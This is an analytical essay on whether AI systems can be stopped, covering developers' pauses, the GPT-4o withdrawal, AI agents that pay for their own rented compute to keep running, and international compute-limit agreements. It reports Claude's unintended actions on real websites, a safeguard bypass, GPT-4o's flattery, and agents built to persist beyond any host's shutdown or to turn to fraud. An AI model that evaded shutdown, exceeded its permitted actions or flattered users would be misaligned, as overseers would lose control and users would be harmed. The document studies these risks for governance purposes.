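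In October Anthropic reported that, during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This may make some tests less realistic, but Anthropic lost little or no revenue because nobody pays it to run them. It did not cut off internet access for paying Claude customers.

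Anthropic's largest announced delay came on 30 November, when it pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its developers' intentions and human values. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework shortly before the delay, on the eve of its stock market listing. But Amodei described the delay as voluntary and said no security incident had caused it.

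Six weeks is a noticeable delay in this race. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, the delay formula implies that a developer that lost 12% of its training compute would get there six weeks late. If it falls tenfold a year, the developer would have to lose 23% for the same delay. But a company that delays training still has its chips, and during a shortage it can use them to serve more customers.

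Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market next opened. That was a gain of about $70 billion if the company was worth around $1 trillion, the valuation it had reportedly sought. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours that Anthropic's AI had found a way to defeat encryption spread over the same weekend and may also have raised the price.

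Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants lawmakers to require all companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days. A company loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too, which may be why he proposes a much longer wait than Anthropic will try alone.

A government, by contrast, has kept a finished model away from customers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that Claude Fable was offline for at least a week in June 2026, and that the Trump administration said the model could return once Anthropic had blocked a way around its safeguards.

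### GPT-4o and its users

Customers can also make it harder to withdraw a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT so that a single system could choose how to answer each question. Many users protested. Some had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend and found its successor cold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for them within a week.

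OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o for safety reasons, although it knew of at least one problem with the model. In April 2025 it had reversed an update within days because the update made GPT-4o flatter users too much. Later in August, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. Other families brought similar cases. OpenAI denies responsibility.

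OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said it had built the qualities people liked into newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Some of those users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

Under the denial condition, users' attachment to GPT-4o raised OpenAI's forgone gain in August, and the newer models had lowered it by February. A company that withdrew a popular model because it was dangerous might not be able to reduce its forgone gain as easily, since an equally useful substitute might be equally dangerous.

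### Delaying a model and giving one up

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. In the third quarter the company took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. It therefore needs money from investors who expect growth, some of whom also supply its compute.

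Delaying the next model doesn't immediately reduce this revenue. Suppose a six-week delay to add extra safeguards loses OpenAI 2% of a year's revenue, or $1 billion, because some customers move to a rival. Suppose also that the safeguards halve the new model's yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and that OpenAI would bear 5% of the harm. OpenAI's expected savings within a year then exceed the lost revenue if the chance of disaster without the safeguards is above 4%.

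Withdrawing the current models for good would cost far more. OpenAI would lose $50 billion a year in revenue, but it would no longer need the half of its compute that serves users, which costs it about $25 billion a year. If it could rent that compute to others for 7% less than it pays, it would recover about $23 billion and be about $27 billion a year worse off.

| Decision | Forgone gain | Yearly chance of disaster above which OpenAI gains |
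|---|---|---|
| Delay the next model by six weeks | $1 billion, once | 4% |
| Withdraw current models, with a 50% chance that a rival replaces them | $27 billion a year | None |
| Withdraw current models, with no replacement | $27 billion a year | 54% |

In the middle row, withholding compute would save OpenAI only $25 billion a year even if disaster were certain. Society would gain from withholding it once the chance of disaster was above 5.4%, leaving aside what users gain beyond the price they pay. The size of the harm and OpenAI's share of it are made-up numbers from the earlier worked case, but the two decisions would still differ if those numbers changed considerably.

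AI companies have paused training, restricted tests and held back new models for weeks or months. No leading AI company appears to have permanently given up a profitable model because it judged the model too dangerous. Their record is good evidence that they will accept short technical stops, but little evidence of whether they would accept a lasting loss. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

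### Is it futile to pause alone?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. OpenAI likewise argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. These are all reasons to think that r is close to one in the denial condition, and that a refusal would therefore prevent almost no harm.

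The best reason to think one company's pause would help, even if its rivals continue, is that each developer adds its own risk. Suppose three companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If one company stops and the others' risks stay the same, the chance falls to about 2%. The pause fails to reduce the total risk only if it raises the other two companies' chances to about 1.5% each or more.

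A careful company has a better case for continuing. If its own chance of causing a disaster is 0.5% and each of its two rivals' is 2%, the total chance is 4.4%, and it falls only to 4.0% if the careful company stops. The rivals would cancel that benefit if their own chances rose from 2% to just over 2.2%, which could easily happen if they took over its customers and stopped copying its safety methods. But every company has a financial motive to believe that it is the careful one.

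Amodei's own account of how Anthropic influences other companies also weakens the case against pausing alone. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices because job candidates and customers value them. If that works for safeguards, it could work for pauses too, and a pause that rivals copied would not give them the lead. Mowshowitz points out that a company that races to stay in front also gives its rivals a reason to race. A leader that slowed down would remove some of that pressure.

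The events of 2026 modestly support this reply. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, and neither dropped out of the leading group. But the companies were responding to similar accidents, so neither pause necessarily influenced the other, and both pauses were short. A company that stopped for years would probably lose its customers and most of its influence, unless its rivals had also agreed to stop.

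Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. But he and the other executives who would make that judgment own shares that would lose most of their value if the company stopped.

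## What if an AI can pay for its own compute?

An AI company can switch off the models it runs, but it may be unable to stop an AI agent that someone else runs on rented chips. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, for example by browsing websites, writing programs and placing orders. If an agent earns enough to cover its server bills, it can keep running without anyone else funding it, and whoever controls the chips has to turn away a paying customer to stop it.

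### Earning, paying and continuing

A detailed account of such systems comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. The agent sells something online, such as a poster design, and the buyer pays into a cryptocurrency wallet that the agent controls. The agent spends the money on servers and on the model it runs on, then looks for the next job. It can fund itself over a given period if

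expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

In an earlier version of the paper, Qu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns $5 from a job and pays $0.75 in running costs. They also cite a user's report that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a figure from the Chinese company MiniMax that one of its models costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent with these earnings and costs would have about $32 left each week if it ran continuously, but the two figures come from different systems.

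Qu and colleagues see several barriers to agents paying for their own compute. Small errors accumulate over long jobs, and an agent that changes its own methods can break ones that worked. Websites check identities and ban automated accounts, and attackers can trick an agent into sending them money. Hardly any benchmark measures income and costs together. The evidence can also be read in different ways, since Qu and colleagues cited a test of freelance work in March 2026 as a sign that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks, then cited the same test in April as a sign that agents struggle to earn money consistently.

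An agent that pays for its own compute still stops when its host shuts down the server. Qu and colleagues think that agents able to move between hosts would be hard for any one host to stop, but they acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

### What the projects of 2026 earned

The project that most openly pursues this goal is Conway, whose agents are called automatons. Its founder, Sigil Wen, describes an automaton as an AI agent that needs no human operator and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of a February interview, thousands of these agents were already running, and they used up $1,000 of server credits within minutes. The summary gives no figures for what they earned.

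Conway also rents servers to the agents, so it can profit from agents that lose money, as long as someone keeps topping up their credits. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an account published by an agent called Fortune Cat, describes more than 230 hours on Conway's servers and a remaining balance of about $7.61. The balance doesn't show whether the money came from customers or from the person who launched the agent.

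The clearest reports of income and costs show a large loss. *79 days, $2370 spent, $50 earned*, by samiopenlife, describes an agent that had a budget of $30 a day and earned about 2% of its costs. Platforms suspended its accounts or rejected its bids, and all five ways it tried to find work failed within 40 days.

Another owner gave an agent $50 and the goal of earning $750 for a computer. *I gave my AI agent $50* reports that the agent succeeded, but it seems to have had help. On its first day, it made $3.55 from a collection of prompts that customers could also download for free. Downloads jumped the next day, after the owner wrote a Reddit post seen by more than 200,000 people. Some buyers may have paid because they liked the experiment, and such income would be hard to repeat once these agents were common.

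Much larger sums have gone into cryptocurrency tokens that promoters sell by pointing to an AI agent. Researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a university research group, looked at more than 1,900 projects. The Defiant's *Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous On-Chain Trading* reports that the tokens had a combined value of over $3 billion, yet most platforms showed no clear evidence that an AI was trading by itself. Token holders lost a total of $191.7 million. Selling a token can pay for a server, but this income depends on investors' hopes and can stop when those hopes fade.

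None of this documents an agent that has covered its full costs for months by selling its work. Most of the evidence comes from owners' own reports, and someone with a profitable agent might keep quiet about it. But platforms don't want automated accounts, and better models won't necessarily remove this common cause of the failures.

### Why a success rate is not a profit

Agents have become much better at paid work. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that human professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. They gave AI agents the same instructions and files the professionals had received. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

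The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

These scores don't measure what the work cost to do or what it would have paid. The projects that agents complete can pay less than average. The best agent of 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects but would have earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%.

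An agent also has to pay for its failures. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and 15.8% of its projects were accepted. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost $949, more than the average payment of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same spending would come to $363 for each accepted project, which is below the average payment but well above the median of $200. The true costs are probably lower, because $150 was a ceiling.

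The index also gives each agent its projects, whereas a self-funding agent would have to find clients, win their trust and answer their questions. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require contact with the client. A self-funding agent would also have to judge when its work was good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. An agent that relied on such a judge would send out a lot of bad work, and clients would soon stop hiring it.

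### Breaking even on rented chips

An agent that runs a model with public weights can rent chips directly. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, one chip costs about $460 a week, and the blog-writing agent's $200 would have paid for 73 hours.

The table shows how much work an agent would need to cover its rent if every accepted job paid $200 and it had no other costs. Thirty-eight H100s can hold a model as large as GLM-5.5, but the smaller set-ups can hold only smaller models.

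| Chips | Rent per week | Accepted jobs needed per week | Attempts needed at a 41.3% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | $460 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 8 H100s | $3,683 | 18 | 45 |
| 38 H100s | $17,492 | 87 | 212 |

The last column is optimistic because the 41.3% is from Fable 5.2, whose weights are not public. A small customer may also pay closer to the typical advertised price of $3.53 an hour, which would raise every number by 29%. But a server can work on many jobs at once, so an agent with plenty of orders might easily manage 45 attempts a week, though finding 18 clients a week who will pay $200 is probably harder.

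An agent that uses Fable 5.2 itself has to pay Anthropic $40 per million output tokens. An attempt at a $200 job with a 41.3% chance of success brings in $82.60 on average, so the agent breaks even at about 2 million output tokens per attempt if it has no other costs. It would also depend on Anthropic, which can close its account.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything. It could survive on one profitable kind of work, or run only when work is available, and falling costs will give it more kinds of work to choose from. But cheaper AI also helps every company that sells the same work, and competition among them will push prices down. Lower prices would hurt an owner who wants a profit more than they would hurt an agent that has no owner to pay and only needs to cover its costs.

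A forum essay, *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, argues that someone has to pay for a dangerous agent's compute, and that safety researchers underrate this constraint. It suggests that agents, each paired with a second agent that checks its work, could plausibly start to support themselves from late 2027. The constraint is weaker for an agent that has a rich sponsor or commits crimes. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue may find fraud more profitable than honest work, so the agents best able to pay for their compute could also be among the most harmful.

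### The host and the owner

Suppose an agent rents eight H100s for $192,000 a year. It earns $500,000, has $8,000 of other costs, and passes the remaining $300,000 to its owner. The rent is based on the October price, and the other numbers are made up.

Either the host or the owner could stop the agent, but each would bear almost none of the harm it might do to strangers. The denial condition is therefore met only if a penalty outweighs the gain from keeping the agent running. The table is based on an assumed 10% chance each year that an authority catches and fines whoever keeps it running.

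| Who could stop the agent | Forgone gain per year | Fine needed | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host that can rent the chips to someone else for 7% less | $13,000 | $130,000 | Look for another host |
| A host whose chips would stand idle | Up to $192,000 | Up to $1.9 million | Look for another host |
| The owner | $300,000 | $3 million | Nothing, if the owner controls its money and accounts |

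A host with other customers waiting has little reason to keep an AI as a customer, and a modest fine or some bad publicity could be enough to make the host drop it. Demand for compute changes from month to month, though. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, but H100 rents rose in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

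One host's refusal achieves little, however, because very many companies can supply eight chips and the agent needs only one of them to accept. Some hosts will also want this business. Conway was set up to serve self-funding agents, so it would lose little by refusing one but would lose its intended customers by refusing them all.

The owner may be the only one who can stop the agent for good, and is the only one who would give up the whole profit by doing so. The loss is smaller if the owner could make similar money with a safer agent. A $3 million fine is more than many people own, so the threat of it might not deter them.

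Qu and colleagues expect that most early agents will have an owner who benefits. They describe three arrangements. In the first, the agent and its copies share a wallet with the developer. In the second, each copy keeps its own wallet and pays the developer part of its surplus. In the third, the copies keep everything. The first two give developers a reason to build such agents, and a shared wallet also lets the developer stop them by withdrawing the money. Under the third, nobody has a financial motive to protect the agents, but there may be nobody who can be told to switch them off.

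### Checks on identity and payment

If know-your-customer rules for compute covered only customers large enough to train advanced models, they would miss such agents. Eight H100s are about 1% of the 758 that trigger the US rule on remote access. A threshold that low would cover many ordinary small businesses.

A simpler duty would be to refuse any account unless a verified person accepts responsibility for it. This would change a host's decision if the law punished violations, because the host would no longer need to judge whether an agent was dangerous. Without a law, a careful host would lose anonymous customers to careless hosts.

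The same check would affect the owner more. If it raised the owner's chance of getting caught from 10% to 50%, the fine needed to outweigh $300,000 a year would fall from $3 million to $600,000. An owner could still pay someone else to sign up, and the experiment with company-formation firms suggests that some hosts would not check carefully.

*AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan block agents that can pay, and that a small Boston company hopes to change this with a system that identifies whom an agent works for. If the system succeeds, agents with an accountable owner will find it easier to earn money. Anonymous agents may still be blocked, which would limit their income even if some host were willing to sell them compute.

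Payments offer another point of control. Fortune Cat pays its bills in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, whose issuer, Circle, can freeze coins held at a particular address, even though Qu and colleagues say that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. An owner who wants to spend the profit must usually also exchange it for ordinary money, often through a business that checks identities. Freezing or seizing the profit directly reduces the owner's gain, whatever else the owner has. Cryptocurrency rules are not yet designed for this. Wu (2026) points out in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the regulators who wrote them did not expect software to make payments with no human involved.

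Qu and colleagues consider a limited legal status for agents with no owner. Such an agent could be sued and fined, and could be required to carry insurance or post a bond, a deposit that it would forfeit if it did harm. People would remain liable for agents that they help or profit from, since owners might otherwise use the agent's legal status to avoid liability. Qu and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how automated systems acquire compute, and adding costs or human checks where software acts alone.

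They concede that such controls would make self-funding agents rarer without eliminating them. A bond has the advantage of taking money out of the agent's hands before any harm occurs. But it covers harm only up to its own amount, and an agent that earns $500,000 a year could not post a bond large enough to cover a disaster.

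## Can rivals agree to withhold compute together?

AI companies that doubt the value of pausing alone often say that rivals should slow down together. Such an agreement would change two terms in the denial condition. If every party keeps to it, nobody supplies an AI that one of them has refused, so r falls to zero. A company that holds back its model also has a smaller forgone gain, because its customers have no better product to move to. In the example of the six-week delay, OpenAI lost $1 billion because some customers went to a rival. If Anthropic and Google delayed for the same six weeks, most of those customers would probably stay.

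Parties to the agreement would still forgo the rest of the gain. The cloud provider in the worked case would give up $2 billion a year by refusing, and with r at zero it would save only $0.5 billion. An agreement also creates a new temptation, because a party that breaks it while the others keep it has the market to itself.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. For each outcome, the first made-up number is how good it is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

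| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

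Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does worse by racing than by holding back, so an agreement to hold back is stable once both are keeping it. But A still does better by racing if it expects B to race, so both could keep racing and get only 1 each. If A thinks the probability that B will hold back is c, holding back is worth 3c to A on average and racing is worth 2c + (1 − c). Holding back is better when c is above 50%. If racing alone were worth 2.9 instead of 2, A would have to be about 91% sure that B would hold back.

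These two versions correspond to different beliefs about danger. The payoff of 5 fits leaders who think that whoever builds the most powerful AI first can control it and will gain a lasting advantage. The payoff of 2 fits leaders who think they might well lose control of it. If winning is worth 5 but has a probability d of ending in a disaster worth −5 to the winner, racing alone is worth 5(1 − d) − 5d, or 5 − 10d. That falls below 3 when d exceeds 20%, and at 30% it is 2. A disaster would lower other payoffs in the table too, but the agreement's stability depends only on whether racing alone is worth more than 3.

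A holds back in this example because B has stopped, so only A could cause the disaster. In the race that Tan models, the rival will cause the same disaster anyway, so the danger gives neither party a reason to hold back. The danger can therefore restrain them only if both believe in it and each knows that the other does. If B thinks the risk is 2%, B will race, and A will race too once it realises this.

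### Repeated dealings and slow detection

Rivals who deal with each other for years can sometimes keep an agreement even when racing alone is worth 5, because each can punish the other later. Suppose that after any cheating both sides race from then on. Let w be how much a party values the next round compared with the present one, allowing for the chance that there is no next round. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

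w ≥ 1/2

If the other party takes k rounds to notice, the cheater gets 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ 1/2. A delay of two rounds requires w to be at least 0.71, and a delay of five requires at least 0.87. Inspections that reveal cheating sooner can therefore stabilise an agreement without any new penalty.

The punishment means little if the first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, gains a lead that nobody can reverse. There is then no later round in which to punish the winner, so w is close to zero.

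### Stopping large training runs everywhere

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft that borrows principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. More recent proposals give more detail on how to stop a party that breaks the rules.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set size, for example 10²⁵ FLOP. An international body would track chips from the factory to the user, governments would license buyers and cap production, and chips would be designed not to exceed a limit. The aim is to make dangerous runs physically difficult as well as illegal.

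These controls would lower the expected payoff of racing alone. If they stop a lone racer with probability m and leave it with nothing, racing is worth 5(1 − m), which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement once m exceeds 40%. The controls could therefore deter cheating even if they often failed. But a developer can split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit, which Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to detect.

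Under their production caps, chip sellers may earn nearly as much as before, because the price rises when all of them produce less, whereas a seller that refuses a customer on its own loses the sale. The higher price also increases the reward for secretly producing more. The proposal does not assume that governments already want a pause, so it leaves open why those that profit from AI would install the button.

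The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a stricter treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The institute's researchers call these thresholds best guesses. The largest runs so far have probably used well over a hundred times the training limit, and DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the limit. Sixteen H100s in steady use would take almost five years to reach it.

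A fixed compute limit restrains AI less as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve in about four years what 10²⁶ achieves now, or in two years if it falls tenfold. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is much harder to police than chips because a new method can spread as a text file.

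The draft treaty would let companies keep running today's models, so they would keep their present income but lose future growth. That makes it easier to accept than a shutdown, though investors have paid for that growth. Members could respond to violations with measures ranging from sanctions to, in an extreme case, disabling a data centre. The treaty directly addresses the profit from cheating, but it relies on the two governments with the most to gain from AI for enforcement.

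### Deterrence between rivals

A rival government can stop someone else's AI without giving up any income. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a situation analogous to nuclear deterrence. If one state seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, the others can sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack on its data centres. Each state expects this and therefore holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing an incentive that major powers may soon have, not advocating attacks.

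In the denial condition, the saboteur's g is negative because it gains when its rival's AI stops. Sabotage therefore solves the problem of a controller who profits from the AI better than any other proposal does. It also only needs to succeed more than 40% of the time to make racing alone unattractive in the first table, by the same arithmetic as for the Pause Button.

But the threat works only if the rival would carry it out. Suppose that B would get 0 if A won the race, and that successful sabotage would leave A with nothing and return B to 3. If an attack is sure to succeed, B will carry it out as long as it loses less than 3 by doing so. A cyberattack might meet that condition, while a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country could bring far greater losses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies protected their data centres well enough against cyberattacks and other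 sabotage, the scheme would depend on missiles alone and would become dangerously unstable. It also predicts that deterrence would slow AI without stopping it permanently.

A government that might sabotage a rival's AI also has different motives from the public. It would try to stop even a safe AI if that AI gave the rival military power, and it would have little reason to stop one that harmed only the rival's citizens. The threat of sabotage is therefore most useful against a race to dominate other states, and does almost nothing about ordinary harms from AI that sells well.

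### Altman and Brockman's shared limits

AI companies have started to propose agreements of their own. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If OpenAI acts on that belief, it has less to gain from racing alone than from holding back together with its rivals.

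The proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As it stands, it would make cheating less profitable only by damaging the cheat's reputation.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which depends on how well a model predicts text. For each token, analysts take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and the perplexity is

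perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed such limits about a week earlier. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), loss measures only pretraining and misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, compared with 149 for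 o3, so a limit on loss would have blocked the weaker model first.

Kaplan also argues that a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In the repeated game, a company that did this could race for many rounds before anyone noticed. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

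Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find similar problems in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, though they think a perplexity limit would do some good, if less than other ways of slowing down. They note that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and such a model could satisfy the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly. But they consider a numerical limit harder to manipulate than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

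Comparing losses between companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models each have a total loss of 2 on the same word, but one divides it into two tokens and the other into four, their losses per token are 1 and 0.5. Measuring loss per character would fix this if the companies tested their models on the same text.

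Even a compute limit that everyone obeyed would slow progress, not stop it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall. At that rate, a year's worth of progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

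### Who gains from a common limit?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a plan from Kaplan's employer. Outside evaluators would first get employee-like access to each company. Companies in democratic countries would then adopt limits together, and coordination with authoritarian governments would come last. The evaluators would make it easier to notice companies cheating on the limits. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support. In a later essay, he asks Congress for a law to set the pace, which would bind companies whether or not they agreed.

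Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and that the industry should not regulate itself. A shared limit can favour the leader by preserving its lead. If holding back together is worth 4 to the leader but only 1.5 to a follower, and racing alone is worth 2 to the follower, the follower will race and the agreement will fail unless the leader offers it something more. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which suggests that the leading companies don't think they are too far behind to agree.

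China has good reason to distrust an agreement to withhold compute. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls, and Chinese leaders could see this as an attempt to make their compute shortage permanent. Washington could offer chips in return for a verified limit, but that would strengthen the country it fears most. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would require much less of either side.

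### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to start with principles that more countries can accept. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

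None of the four guardrails limits compute or penalises a country that ignores it. Disclosure and independent checks would still help rivals see whether the others are holding back, which would raise c and lower k. The G20 includes the United States and China but not Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Britain would give up little by signing, since it controls few of the chips and none of the largest AI companies.

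### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Suppliers of advanced technology have previously kept an agreement to refuse a customer. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty. Its members agreed on lists of restricted goods, any member could veto an exception, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

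The members mostly complied for four decades. The Soviet bloc could not openly buy the best Western computers and machine tools, so it smuggled or copied them. Its computers stayed years behind, partly because of the controls and partly because of poor planning. In 1951 Congress threatened to withhold aid from countries that shipped forbidden goods. Western European countries had more trade to lose than the United States, and they pressed successfully for shorter lists of banned goods in the 1950s. In the 1970s the United States itself asked for many exceptions, when it wanted better relations with Moscow.

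The best-known violation began in the early 1980s, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold computer-controlled milling machines worth about $17 million to a shipyard in Leningrad. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk supplied the controllers. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers, but the sellers described them to their governments as simpler models that CoCom allowed. A former employee of the trading company involved informed CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial, and the case became public only in 1987. Norwegian investigators found that companies in other member countries had made similar sales.

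A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two of its managers suspended sentences. If the company made only a 5% profit on the sale, it earned about fifty times the fine, so the fine could not have deterred it even if detection had been certain. Most of the military harm fell on the United States, which imposed the larger penalty. Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the country for three years and stopped the US government from buying most goods from its parent company, Toshiba. Toshiba's chairman and president had already resigned. Japan also increased its prison sentences for illegal exports.

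### When such agreements have held

CoCom worked best when its members agreed on the danger and when a member harmed by another's cheating could shut the cheater out of a large market. It also depended on there being few suppliers. Its members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet threat had disappeared. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide for itself what to export. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Wassenaar as a precedent for the Pause Button, but CoCom, whose members could veto one another's exports, is closer to what a pause would require.

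Chip supply still meets some of these conditions. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China. Three governments were enough because few companies make these machines.

However, CoCom's members withheld goods from an opponent, while a common pause would require rivals to withhold compute from their own companies. Agreements of that kind have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which provided for no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Countries largely kept the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Producers could sell substitutes, which made the agreement easier to obey, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

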